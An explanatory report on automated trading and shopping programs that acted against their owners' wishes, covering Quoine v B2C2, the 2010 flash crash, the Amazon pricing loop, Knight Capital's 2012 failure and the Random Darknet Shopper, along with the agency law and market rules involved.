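# Trading and shopping bots that acted against their owners' wishes: the incidents, the court rulings and the lessons

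## How a program can trade or buy for someone, and how its acts can differ from what that person wants

Trading bots and shopping bots are programs that make deals for their owners. They post prices, accept other people's prices and pay, without a person approving each deal first. The owner usually gets roughly the deal she would have made herself, but sometimes she doesn't, and someone has to bear the loss.

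On 19 April 2017 a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled the 13 trades the next day. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract and won, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

The other central case is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program made as a Swiss art project. It spent a weekly budget of bitcoin on goods picked at random from an online black market and had them mailed to a gallery. Police confiscated its purchases in 2015.

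Both programs followed their code. Understanding how trouble could still arise requires a little knowledge of computing, markets and law.

### A rule that works and a result nobody wanted

B2C2's software was a deterministic algorithm, meaning a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Such software, the Singapore Court of Appeal added, cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. That sounds reassuring, but three lines are enough to show how little comfort it gives an owner. Suppose a dealer has paid 300 dollars for a used camera, lists it online and leaves the price to this program:

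1. Find the lowest price that any other seller asks for the same camera.
2. Ask one dollar less.
3. If nobody else is selling one, ask 900 dollars.

A rival who means to ask 400 dollars types 40 by mistake. The program asks 39, and someone buys the camera within a minute. The program will ask 39 whenever a rival asks 40, and a tester who compared the code with the three lines would find no fault in it. The dealer wanted to undercut her rivals without selling at a loss, but she wrote down only the undercutting and left the 300 dollars out of the rule.

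Line 3 can go wrong too. The dealer entered 900 so that the program would always have a price to post, and she never expected anyone to pay it. But if the other sellers run out one evening and a buyer's program is set to get the camera at any price, it will pay the 900, giving the dealer a windfall and the buyer a reason to complain.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a gap between the programmer's "true preferences" and the objective she actually specified, which the standard AI textbook calls the value alignment problem. The gap closes when the program's world is small enough. A chess program's goal can be stated completely because the program perceives only the board and can only move pieces. For a self-driving car, somebody has to decide whether the best route is the fastest, the shortest or the one without tolls, and there will always be another such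 question, so the goal can't be stated completely. Markets are more like roads than like chess because the inputs come from strangers, who make typing errors.

So a deterministic program may still surprise its owner. But a rule-based program has a finite number of responses, as Desai and Riedl note, and an engineer can trace a bad one back to the line that caused it, even if there were far too many to test in advance. Programs built on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are different. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a probabilistic model generates its plan on the spot, while older software follows a fixed path. The dealer could tell such a program in plain English never to sell at a loss, and it might still sell at a loss. The Random Darknet Shopper falls between the two types because its code was simple but a random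 draw chose the goods. It counts as deterministic only if one treats the draw as part of the input.

### Order books and what happens when they run thin

On an exchange, the price comes from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A trader can send two main kinds of order. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book if nobody will meet that price. The standing offers in the book are limit orders. A market order trades at once at the best price available, whatever that is.

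Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who profit from the difference between the two prices. For example, a market maker might offer to buy a certain coin at 98 dollars and sell it at 100. It earns two dollars on each coin it buys and resells, and other traders always have someone to trade with. On an ordinary day it has 50 coins on offer at 100 dollars, so a market order to buy 10 coins costs 1,000 dollars.

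Now suppose that the market maker's program stops, and its offers drop out of the book. The same market order for 10 coins meets what is left:

| Price asked (dollars) | Coins on offer | Coins bought | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 104 | 3 | 3 | 312 |
| 130 | 1 | 1 | 130 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 4 | 20,000 |

The buyer pays 20,642 dollars, almost all of it for the last four coins. Every piece of software involved has worked correctly. The exchange filled each part of the order at the best price available, but that price had become absurd. A limit order at 110 dollars would have bought five coins for 512 dollars and left an offer to buy the other five open in the order book.

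A trader who asks 5,000 dollars for a 100-dollar coin usually doesn't hope to get it. The trader may have a duty to keep a quote in the book at all times, or may have given a program a preset price to use when the book contains too little to calculate one from, much as the dealer did with her 900 dollars. These offers do no harm as long as the book also holds better ones, which trade first.

Market orders can also come from an exchange's own software. Exchanges lend money and coins to traders, and when a borrower's collateral appears too small, the software may automatically close the position by sending market orders in the borrower's name, which is called forced closure. On the exchange where B2C2 traded, the borrower got no warning of the forced closure and did not know at what prices it would happen.

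### Principals, agents and tools

When a human makes a deal for someone else, the law has settled rules for deciding whom the deal binds. The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. It defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's authority is the range of acts by which the agent can bind the principal.

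Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown him, so it can extend beyond the spoken instruction. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who, at three in the afternoon, hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for 150 dollars, although UPS would have charged 100 and the post office 75. The boss probably has to pay, because the document was urgent and his silence about carriers left the choice to the assistant. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) had earlier described a similar errand with a 100-dollar limit, where an agent who spends 150 has exceeded his authority and may owe the extra 50 himself.

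Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm must honour an employee's orders if its own conduct leads a supplier reasonably to believe that the employee may place them, whatever it has told the employee in private. A firm that dismisses its buyer without telling its suppliers may well have to pay for orders the buyer places afterwards. This is hard on the firm, but Desai and Riedl point out that under the opposite rule principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and nobody would risk dealing with an agent.

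A program fits badly into this scheme because it cannot agree to act for anyone and the threat of damages does not restrain it. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the Institute's official commentary, under which a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and is, at present, an instrumentality of the person who uses it. Powell would like the law to change and emphasizes the words "at present". The law has not yet changed. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues wrote that no AI system had received legal personality.

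Lawyers therefore usually treat a trading or shopping program as a tool. Attribution, the legal step of treating an act as a particular person's, is then simple, because the person who uses the tool is the one who has acted. If a person buying for an owner overspends, the owner can show that the seller had no good reason to believe in the buyer's authority, or she can pay the seller and recover the money from the buyer. She can do neither with a program, because a tool has no authority to exceed and no money to repay her with. She must find an argument against the other party to the deal or against the company that supplied the software, and Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation.

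### Four situations

"The bot acted against its owner's wishes" can describe at least four different situations, and both the blame and the remedy depend on which one occurred.

The instructions may misstate what the person wants. This happened with the camera sold for 39 dollars, where the dealer had a definite preference that she could have written down but did not.

The wrong code can also run. Suppose the dealer notices her omission and adds a fourth line, "never ask less than 300 dollars", but her web host goes on running the old version. Her instructions now match her wish, but the program is still following the old ones, so rereading her new rule will not show her what went wrong.

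Events may also arise that nobody considered. B2C2's programmer knew that his software would post its preset price if the order book emptied, but the trial judge accepted that he had never thought of a trade at that price as a real possibility. People will disagree about whether some cases belong here or are misstated wishes. A rough test is whether the owner would have spotted the problem if she had reread her rule on an ordinary day. The camera dealer surely would have. B2C2's case is less clear, because the preset price served a sensible purpose, keeping the software running, and led to a sale only because of a failure at another firm.

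Finally, the owner may deliberately leave the choice to the program, as the artists behind the Random Darknet Shopper did. The traveller imagined by Desai and Riedl leaves part of the choice to an AI system when she asks it to book two weeks in Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences". In these cases the owner has no exact wish to compare with the result. The traveller can object only that no sensible person would have understood her request that way, which is very close to the legal question about an assistant and an expensive courier.

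### Contracts a firm did not know it had made

Well before trading bots existed, English judges had to consider whether a firm can have a contract that no one at the firm knows about. The case began in 1964, when Francis Thornton drove to an automatic garage in London that had no attendant. A light turned from red to green, a machine issued a ticket, and he took it and drove in. When he came back, he was severely injured in an accident for which he and the company were equally at fault. The company relied on small print on the ticket, which referred to conditions displayed inside the premises. One of those conditions excluded liability for injury to customers.

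The company lost in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd*, which the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided in 1970 and lawyers usually cite as 1971, the year it was reported. Lord Denning reasoned that a customer can refuse a ticket from a clerk but is committed when he deals with a machine: "He may protest to the machine, even swear at it", and it will make no difference. The owner therefore makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by putting in his money or, in this case, by driving up to the light. The ticket came after that, too late to add terms to the contract.

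On this view, the company had a contract with Thornton before any employee knew he existed. But the case supports that idea less than its fame suggests, because the dispute was about an exclusion clause and nobody argued that the company's ignorance of its customer prevented a contract. Lord Justice Megaw reserved his opinion on exactly when the contract was formed, and Sir Gordon Willmer declined to go further into the question.

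The software in *Software Solutions Partners*, a tax case decided by the English High Court in 2007, comes closer to a modern trading program. Insurance brokers used the company's software to deal with insurers. Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007) reported the customs authority's ruling that the software could assess and accept risks for the insurers and that the company's services were not exempt from value added tax. The court therefore had to look at how the policies were made. A broker typed in the customer's details, and the software calculated quotes from criteria the insurers had agreed in advance. It also checked whether the risk was acceptable, without referring it back to the insurers. Once the customer said yes, it generated the policy.

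The judge held that the policy bound the insurer even before the insurer knew about it. By adopting the software, the insurer had invited brokers to make contracts through it and had agreed to honor them.

The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on this reasoning in 2020, and noted that the English judge had drawn the comparison with Thornton's car park. B2C2 and the buyers of its ether did not know beforehand that they would trade, or on what terms, but a contract still formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer.

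This goes some way beyond the earlier cases. The garage had painted its charges on a board and the insurers had decided what risks they would take, though neither knew about the particular customer. The buyers of B2C2's ether had not set any price. They had, however, chosen to trade on an exchange that closed positions with market orders, and a market order seems to be consent to whatever price is available. An owner who regrets such a deal can still argue that the contract, though made, should not stand. Her most natural argument is unilateral mistake, a defence for a party whose serious error the other side knew of or, in some legal systems, should have known of. The Singapore Court of Appeal also qualified its account of consent, saying that the parties were content to abide by what their algorithms did at least so long as the algorithms stayed within their programmed parameters. An owner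 whose server was running the wrong code might try to rely on that condition.

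## 2010 to 2013: penny trades, a 23-million-dollar book and the Knight Capital failure

For a few minutes during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, there were almost no serious bids for hundreds of American stocks and funds. Market orders to sell kept arriving, and shares in large, healthy companies sold for a cent. The programs involved were simple by today's standards, as were those behind two other failures in the next few years, one involving a pair of online booksellers and the other at one of the biggest stockbrokers in the United States.

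### Market orders and empty books on 6 May 2010

Share prices had been slipping all day, partly because of worry about Greece's debts. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was about 3.9 percent below the previous day's close. Five minutes later it was 9.16 percent below. It then regained 543 points in roughly a minute and a half. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave Congress these figures in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010).

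Most shares fell and rose with the index. About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The other 14 percent fell further, some to a penny. The best bid for Accenture, a consulting firm, dropped from about 30 dollars at 2:47:47 to one cent at 2:47:54. Within a single second, some people sold Accenture shares for a cent while others paid more than 30 dollars.

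The one-cent bids were stub quotes, which market makers post far from the market price only to satisfy their duty to quote. On 6 May, some firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn. Market orders to sell used up the remaining real bids, and the exchanges' software then correctly matched the next orders with the stubs. A few buyers were similarly matched with stub offers far above the market price. James Angel, a finance professor, told the U.S. Senate of a trade in shares of the auction house Sotheby's at 100,000 dollars each.

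Many of the sellers were trying to protect themselves. Suppose an investor owns a share worth 40 dollars and leaves a stop-loss order with her broker at 35. If the price falls to 35, the order becomes a market order to sell, and on a normal day she gets about 34.90. On 6 May the next bid could be one cent. She probably thought of 35 dollars as the least she would accept, but it only triggered the sale and did not set a minimum price. She could have added a minimum of, say, 33 dollars, but then she might not have sold at all in a fast decline. Schapiro told Congress that automated systems "will follow their coded logic regardless of outcome" and that human involvement would probably have prevented the trades at absurd prices.

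The short sales are harder to explain as protection. A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less, so he can gain at most one cent on a share sold for one cent, while his possible loss has no limit. Yet the CFTC and SEC staffs found that short sales made up about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. It is hard to believe that anyone chose those trades. The sellers' programs probably had no minimum price because their owners had never needed one.

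A program without a price limit also seems to have helped start the fall. From about 2:32 to 2:51, one trader sold futures on the S&P 500 share index without a break, averaging nine percent of the volume, and kept selling while the price recovered. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published in September, explained that a mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. It used a program that sold at nine percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through. Tying sales to volume is sensible on most days, since heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume rose sharply, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers.

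How much of the crash this one program caused is debatable. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-774*, Richard Ketchum, who ran the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, blamed many programs that worked in similar ways rather than any single one. He added that computers "are designed when they don't understand something to withdraw", which would explain the missing bids. It is prudent for a firm to switch off its buying program during a panic, but when most firms have the same safeguard, their bids disappear at the same time.

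The stop-loss orders, the short sales and the fund's selling program all seem to have worked as written. Their owners had not specified a price because, in a busy market, such orders had always been filled at a reasonable one.

### How the exchanges arrived at 60 percent

By the evening, the exchanges had decided to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price more than 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. The Lincoln Daily News later reported that the rule covered nearly 21,000 trades.

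The rules already in force set a much lower threshold. For a "clearly erroneous" trade during normal hours, the guidelines in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) were 10 percent for a share priced at 25 dollars or less, 5 percent up to 50 dollars and 3 percent above that. For events involving five or more securities, the threshold was 10 percent. An exchange could set higher thresholds than these, but not lower ones.

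The markets chose the percentage in an afternoon of conference calls, which Eric Noll, an executive vice president of Nasdaq, described to senators in *Testimony of Eric Noll* (2010). Nasdaq opened a call with all the other markets at 3:16. At about 4:00 they agreed to review trades from 2:40, after briefly considering 2:30. They then had what Noll called an "extended discussion" of the percentage, and Nasdaq announced the result at 6:03. Noll gave no formula for the figure. A personal blog, Remmers Report, called it a compromise in an account of his House testimony, *Investors Riled Over 60% Rule From Stock Markets Bizzare 20-Minute Crash* (2010).

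He did give a reason for setting a high threshold. Nasdaq believed that trades near the market price should stand where possible, even if they resulted directly from a mistake or a system error, because firms would otherwise have less reason to prevent their own errors. Every trade also has two parties, and one of them generally wants to keep it. On 6 May Nasdaq cancelled more than 10,400 of the 2.4 million trades it had carried out in those twenty minutes, or less than half of one percent.

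The fixed cutoff for cancelling trades treated investors who had sold at almost the same price very differently. If a share stood at 40 dollars at 2:40, the cutoff was 16 dollars. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it for 15.90 got the share back, and by the end of the day it was worth nearly 40 again. Another investor who sold for 16.10 lost 23.90 for good. The Remmers Report says that investors whose trades narrowly missed being cancelled were furious.

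According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, nearly 70 percent of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade like a company's.

| Price compared with 2:40 p.m. | Trades | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 percent lower | 2,041 | 753,856 |
| 40 to 50 percent lower | 1,151 | 320,661 |
| 50 to 60 percent lower | 1,148 | 344,774 |
| 60 to 70 percent lower | 758 | 314,030 |
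| 70 to 80 percent lower | 505 | 233,617 |
| 80 to 90 percent lower | 775 | 176,632 |
| 90 to 100 percent lower | 9,042 | 3,251,597 |

More than four-fifths of the trades beyond the 60 percent cutoff were at least 90 percent below the earlier price, so a cutoff of 70 or 80 percent would also have covered most of them. A 30 percent cutoff would have added 4,340 trades and about 1.4 million shares. The sellers of those shares took losses that no sensible person would have accepted, and the exchanges let those trades stand.

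Cancelling trades can also cause losses for someone who did nothing wrong. A trader might have bought that 40-dollar share for 15.90 and resold it for 30 a few seconds later. The exchanges cancelled purchases at 15.90, but his sale at 30 stood because it was only 25 percent below the earlier price. He would then owe a share he didn't have, and if he bought one for 40 dollars to deliver, he would lose 10 dollars instead of earning 14.10. Traders like him were among the few willing to buy during the crash, and after such a loss they may well stay out of the next one.

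The SEC was instead unhappy that nobody had known in advance which trades would stand. When it approved new rules that September, it cited reports that the lack of clear guidelines and of transparency about the 60 percent decision had added to investors' confusion. The futures exchange, CME, cancelled no trades. Its software had paused trading in the index futures for five seconds at 2:45, and prices recovered after the pause.

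### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

A year later, a much smaller market malfunctioned with only two programs in it. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gave the new copies' prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, plus shipping.

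The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were independent shops. Amazon let such shops set prices with programs that took account of what others were charging for the same title, as The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained. Eisen checked the two prices every day and worked out each seller's pricing rule. According to his description, quoted in Druett (2011), profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

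One full cycle therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of almost 27 percent a day. After *n* cycles, a starting price *P* has become *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. Suppose that bordeebook's new copy had once cost 35.54 dollars, the same as the cheapest used one:

| Cycles completed | Price (dollars, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.54 |
| 10 | 383 |
| 20 | 4,130 |
| 30 | 44,500 |
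| 40 | 480,000 |
| 50 | 5.2 million |
| 56 | 21.6 million |
| 57 | 27.3 million |

The highest price Eisen saw was 23,698,655.93 dollars, on 18 April 2011. The number of cycles needed to reach it from a starting price of 35.54 dollars is the logarithm of the total increase divided by the logarithm of the increase per cycle: ln(23,698,655.93 / 35.54) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 56.4. At one cycle a day that is about eight weeks, so the loop could have begun in late February. The starting price hardly affects this estimate, since a book that started at 71 dollars would have reached the peak only three days sooner.

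Eisen's observations allow a better check, because they don't depend on a guess about the start. He watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Ten cycles of the two factors raise a price of 2,198,177.95 dollars to 23.7 million, so they are enough to explain the whole rise.

Each rule made sense for the shop that used it. Profnath had a new copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller without cutting its price more than necessary. Few customers will pay 27 percent more than they have to, but Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged the markup because it had no copy. If a customer ordered one, bordeebook would buy profnath's and send it on. With profnath's price at 40 dollars, bordeebook would ask 50.82 dollars and have 10.82 left for postage, fees and profit.

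Either rule would also have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Profnath would have stopped at 0.17 percent below that price, and bordeebook at 27 percent above it. Together, the rules drove prices up because the product of their two factors was greater than one, which neither shop could have seen in its own program. If bordeebook's factor had been 1.001, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly. The mutual fund group's volume rule in 2010 had a similar weakness, because trading volume could rise for reasons unrelated to real demand, including the selling itself.

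A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but neither seems to have had one. The rise ended when someone at profnath noticed and cut the price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Eisen recorded the new price on his blog as 106.23 dollars. Bordeebook soon followed at 134.97 dollars, which is 1.2706 times as much, so its rule was evidently still running.

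There is no sign that anyone bought the book at these prices, so there was no loss to dispute. At worst, the two shops missed a few sales. If the product of their price multipliers had been well below one, they might have sold their stock for pennies and, like the camera dealer, had to explain to a customer that the listed price was not the one they wanted.

### Old code wakes up at Knight Capital

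Knight Capital handled about ten percent of trading in American listed shares, for its customers and for itself. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight changed its order router to take part. The router, SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Most of what is known about its failure comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

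The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally added up the shares bought or sold and stopped Power Peg's child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Knight did not test Power Peg afterwards, presumably because nobody meant to use it again, so nobody learned that it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

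For the 2012 change, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. "Yes" had previously switched on Power Peg. It would now switch on the new code for small investors' orders, and the programmers planned to delete Power Peg at the same time. Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. As a result, "yes" would switch on the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

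From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders for each parent order in rapid succession and kept sending them after the parent had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about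 $3.15 billion in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They suspected the new code because they had just installed it, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

Knight had several limits that could have contained the damage, but none was connected to the router in a way that would stop it. The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a position limit of 2 million dollars that no automatic control enforced. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. A separate control kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the market, but it did not apply to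 these orders because they had come in before the opening.

Knight's situation resembled that of the camera dealer whose web host kept running her old rule, but Knight had stopped using its old instructions nine years earlier, and they no longer worked as their programmers had intended. The SEC focused less on the technician than on the lack of any check on him. It pointed out that Knight had already lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not examine whether its other programs had adequate controls.

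### Why Knight had to keep its trades

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, although Knight's trades were plainly a mistake and benefited only the strangers on the other side. Knight might have hoped that the exchanges would cancel its trades as they had for the sellers of 2010.

In September 2010 the SEC had approved amendments that gave the exchanges clearer standards and less discretion in cancelling erroneous trades. The limits of 10, 5 and 3 percent stayed for errors in fewer than five stocks. If an event involved 5 to 19 stocks, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 10 percent away from a reference price, usually the last price before the trouble began. For events involving 20 or more stocks, such as Knight's, the threshold was 30 percent. If a stock had stood at 20 dollars, only purchases at 26 or more and sales at 14 or less qualified for cancellation.

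Few of Knight's trades were at prices that extreme. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the trading. In the 2010 flash crash, investors had sold modest amounts at ridiculous prices. Knight's prices were mostly believable, but it bought and sold far too much, so a rule that checks only price would miss that kind of error.

One can defend this result on the grounds Noll gave two years earlier. No single firm had caused the penny trades, and an investor with a stop-loss order could hardly have foreseen them. Knight's loss, by contrast, came from its own software, and only Knight could have prevented it. The traders who dealt with Knight could not have known that its orders were a mistake. Many of them had probably resold the shares or made other trades that depended on them, so cancelling 4 million trades would have passed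 Knight's problem on to them. The SEC noted that Knight's orders had already hurt some market participants by moving prices against them, while others had received better prices than they otherwise would have.

Knight believed it had removed Power Peg, so it could have argued that its router had acted outside its programmed parameters, the limit that the Singapore Court of Appeal would later mention. That argument was irrelevant under the exchange rules, where the test was how far the price was from the market, regardless of the reason.

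Knight also had to pay a penalty of 12 million dollars on top of its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. By then Knight was no longer independent, as its parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

### Rules to stop a bad trade before it happens

The market access rule is one of several measures that American regulators and exchanges adopted after the flash crash. Each works at a different point between the owner's instruction and the finished trade.

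Since December 2010, the ban on stub quotes has required a market maker to keep its quotes in the order book within a set distance of the best price in the market, so a bid of one cent no longer satisfies its duty to quote. For the largest stocks, the limit is 8 percent during most of the day. If the best bid is 40 dollars, the firm must enter a bid of at least 36.80. If the market then moves and the gap exceeds 9.5 percent, the firm has to post a new bid. However, the ban doesn't make anyone buy large amounts in a crash, so a wave of selling can still push the price down a long way in small steps.

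Price bands deal with that. The first version, a trial that began in 2010, halted a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes. About 30 companies in the S&P 500 had fallen that fast on 6 May, the Lincoln Daily News reported. But such a halt comes after the price has moved, and by then somebody has already sold at the bottom. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which requires trades to take place within a given price range, as Markets Media's *Loose Cannons* described. The exchanges began to introduce it in April 2013.

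For a large company's shares, the range is normally 5 percent above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the average is 40 dollars, no trade can take place below 38 or above 42. If a market order to sell arrives when the only bid left is 20 dollars, the order would have traded at 20 in 2010, but the bands now prevent that. If the market remains stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes, which gives buyers time to find out whether anything is wrong with the company. Because the average moves with the market, a share can still lose half its value in an afternoon, but only over many minutes and at prices that somebody is willing to pay.

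None of this would have helped Knight much, because most of its trades were close to the market price. The SEC wrote the market access rule for that kind of failure, and it had been in force for a year when Knight failed. The rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, that are out of line in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

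In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC held that this was not the same as complying, a difference the chief executive had not noticed. More importantly, Knight checked orders at several points before they reached the router but hardly at all when they left it. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have shown the fault almost at once. The SEC also thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. The rule required adequate controls, but Knight had to work out for itself where its programs could go wrong, and its compliance reviews had never considered a router malfunction.

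All these rules were in force in 2025. The SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019. The rules on erroneous trades became permanent in 2022 in a narrower form, under which a trade inside the bands during normal hours generally stands if the bands are working.

That settles much of the argument of May 2010 in favour of those who disliked cancelling trades. A buyer in a falling market now has less reason to fear that an exchange will cancel his purchase and leave him owing the shares. People like the investor with the stop-loss order bear the losses. The bands protect her from selling at a cent, but if she sells at a price within them and the market recovers ten minutes later, she has no right to ask for her shares back.

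## 2014 to 2017: shopping bots, seized goods and purchases nobody asked for

Knight Capital could resell the shares its router bought by mistake, but a shopping bot can leave its owner with something that is illegal to possess. This happened to two Swiss artists in the autumn of 2014, and they were not entirely surprised.

### A hundred dollars a week

Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote the Random Darknet Shopper for an exhibition about the darknet, an encrypted part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines cannot reach. Kunst Halle Sankt Gallen (2014), the gallery in eastern Switzerland that hosted the exhibition, listed the dates as 18 October 2014 to 11 January 2015.

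Once a week, the bot spent up to 100 dollars in bitcoin on a random item from Agora, a black market that has since shut down. It had the seller mail the item to the gallery, which put it on display. The museum ZKM describes the software as shopping "uninfluenced by the artists". That is nearly true, though Smoljo mentioned in CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014) that a person had to help it log in.

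The bot first bought a set of fire-brigade master keys, according to Lackman in *Random Darknet Shopper*. It then bought counterfeit sneakers, a scan of a Hungarian passport and a collection of the *Lord of the Rings* books. In early November an envelope arrived with ten yellow ecstasy pills, for which the bot had paid 48 dollars. The artists exhibited them with the other purchases. Weisskopf said in The World's *The Darknet is a space for vice* (2015) that the objects made visitors wonder who sells such things and why, and that people could ask the same about anything they buy but usually don't.

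### Twelve deliveries and a missing handbag

Accounts differ on how many items the bot bought in this first run. The Glass Room's *Random Darknet Shopper*, a text from a later exhibition, gives twelve, as does Next Nature (2015), which counts the pills and 11 other purchases. Vice reported 13. Obiter Dicta's *This Bot Needs a Lawyer* has a longer list, including a gold coin and 1.8 million email addresses, but it covers 2014 to 2016, so it probably also counts purchases from later runs.

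The thirteenth item was most likely a handbag that never arrived. Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* quotes the artists' December 2014 interview with the Guardian. Smoljo said they had 12 items and everything had arrived. Weisskopf then added that one seller could not deliver a handbag and had returned the bitcoins. If the 12 items were only those that arrived, there were 13 orders.

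The individual reports support the same conclusion. Together they list 12 items: the keys, the sneakers, the passport scan, the novels, the pills, a credit card, counterfeit jeans, Moldovan cigarettes, a soft-drink can with a hidden compartment, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a decoy letter and a French cookbook. The World's list also includes a Louis Vuitton handbag.

Vice also called all the purchases except the pills legal, which is generous to a shipment of fake jeans, contraband cigarettes and somebody's passport.

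### The seizure

On the morning of 12 January 2015, the day after the show closed, the public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized the whole work, including the bot. The artists published a statement that week, which Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* reprinted. As they understood it, the office meant to destroy the drugs to keep them from endangering anyone. They called the seizure "an unjustified intervention into freedom of art".

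The prosecutor's spokesman, Andreas Baumann, confirmed to the German office of Vice that the police had come specifically because of the ecstasy and wanted to make sure nobody could get hold of it. He suggested using some other yellow pills in any future show. He said the police first heard of the pills on the Friday evening and obtained the order on Monday morning. That is a little odd, since the pills had been in the gallery for about two months, the gallery stood next door to a police station, and Weisskopf had told CoinDesk in November that newspapers were already writing about the drugs.

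In April the prosecutor returned everything except the pills. According to the artists' statement in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015), the authorities had found that the pills contained MDMA, the active ingredient of ecstasy, and destroyed them. The artists lost $48 worth of pills and had to postpone two exhibitions.

### Nobody chose the pills, but the artists had allowed them

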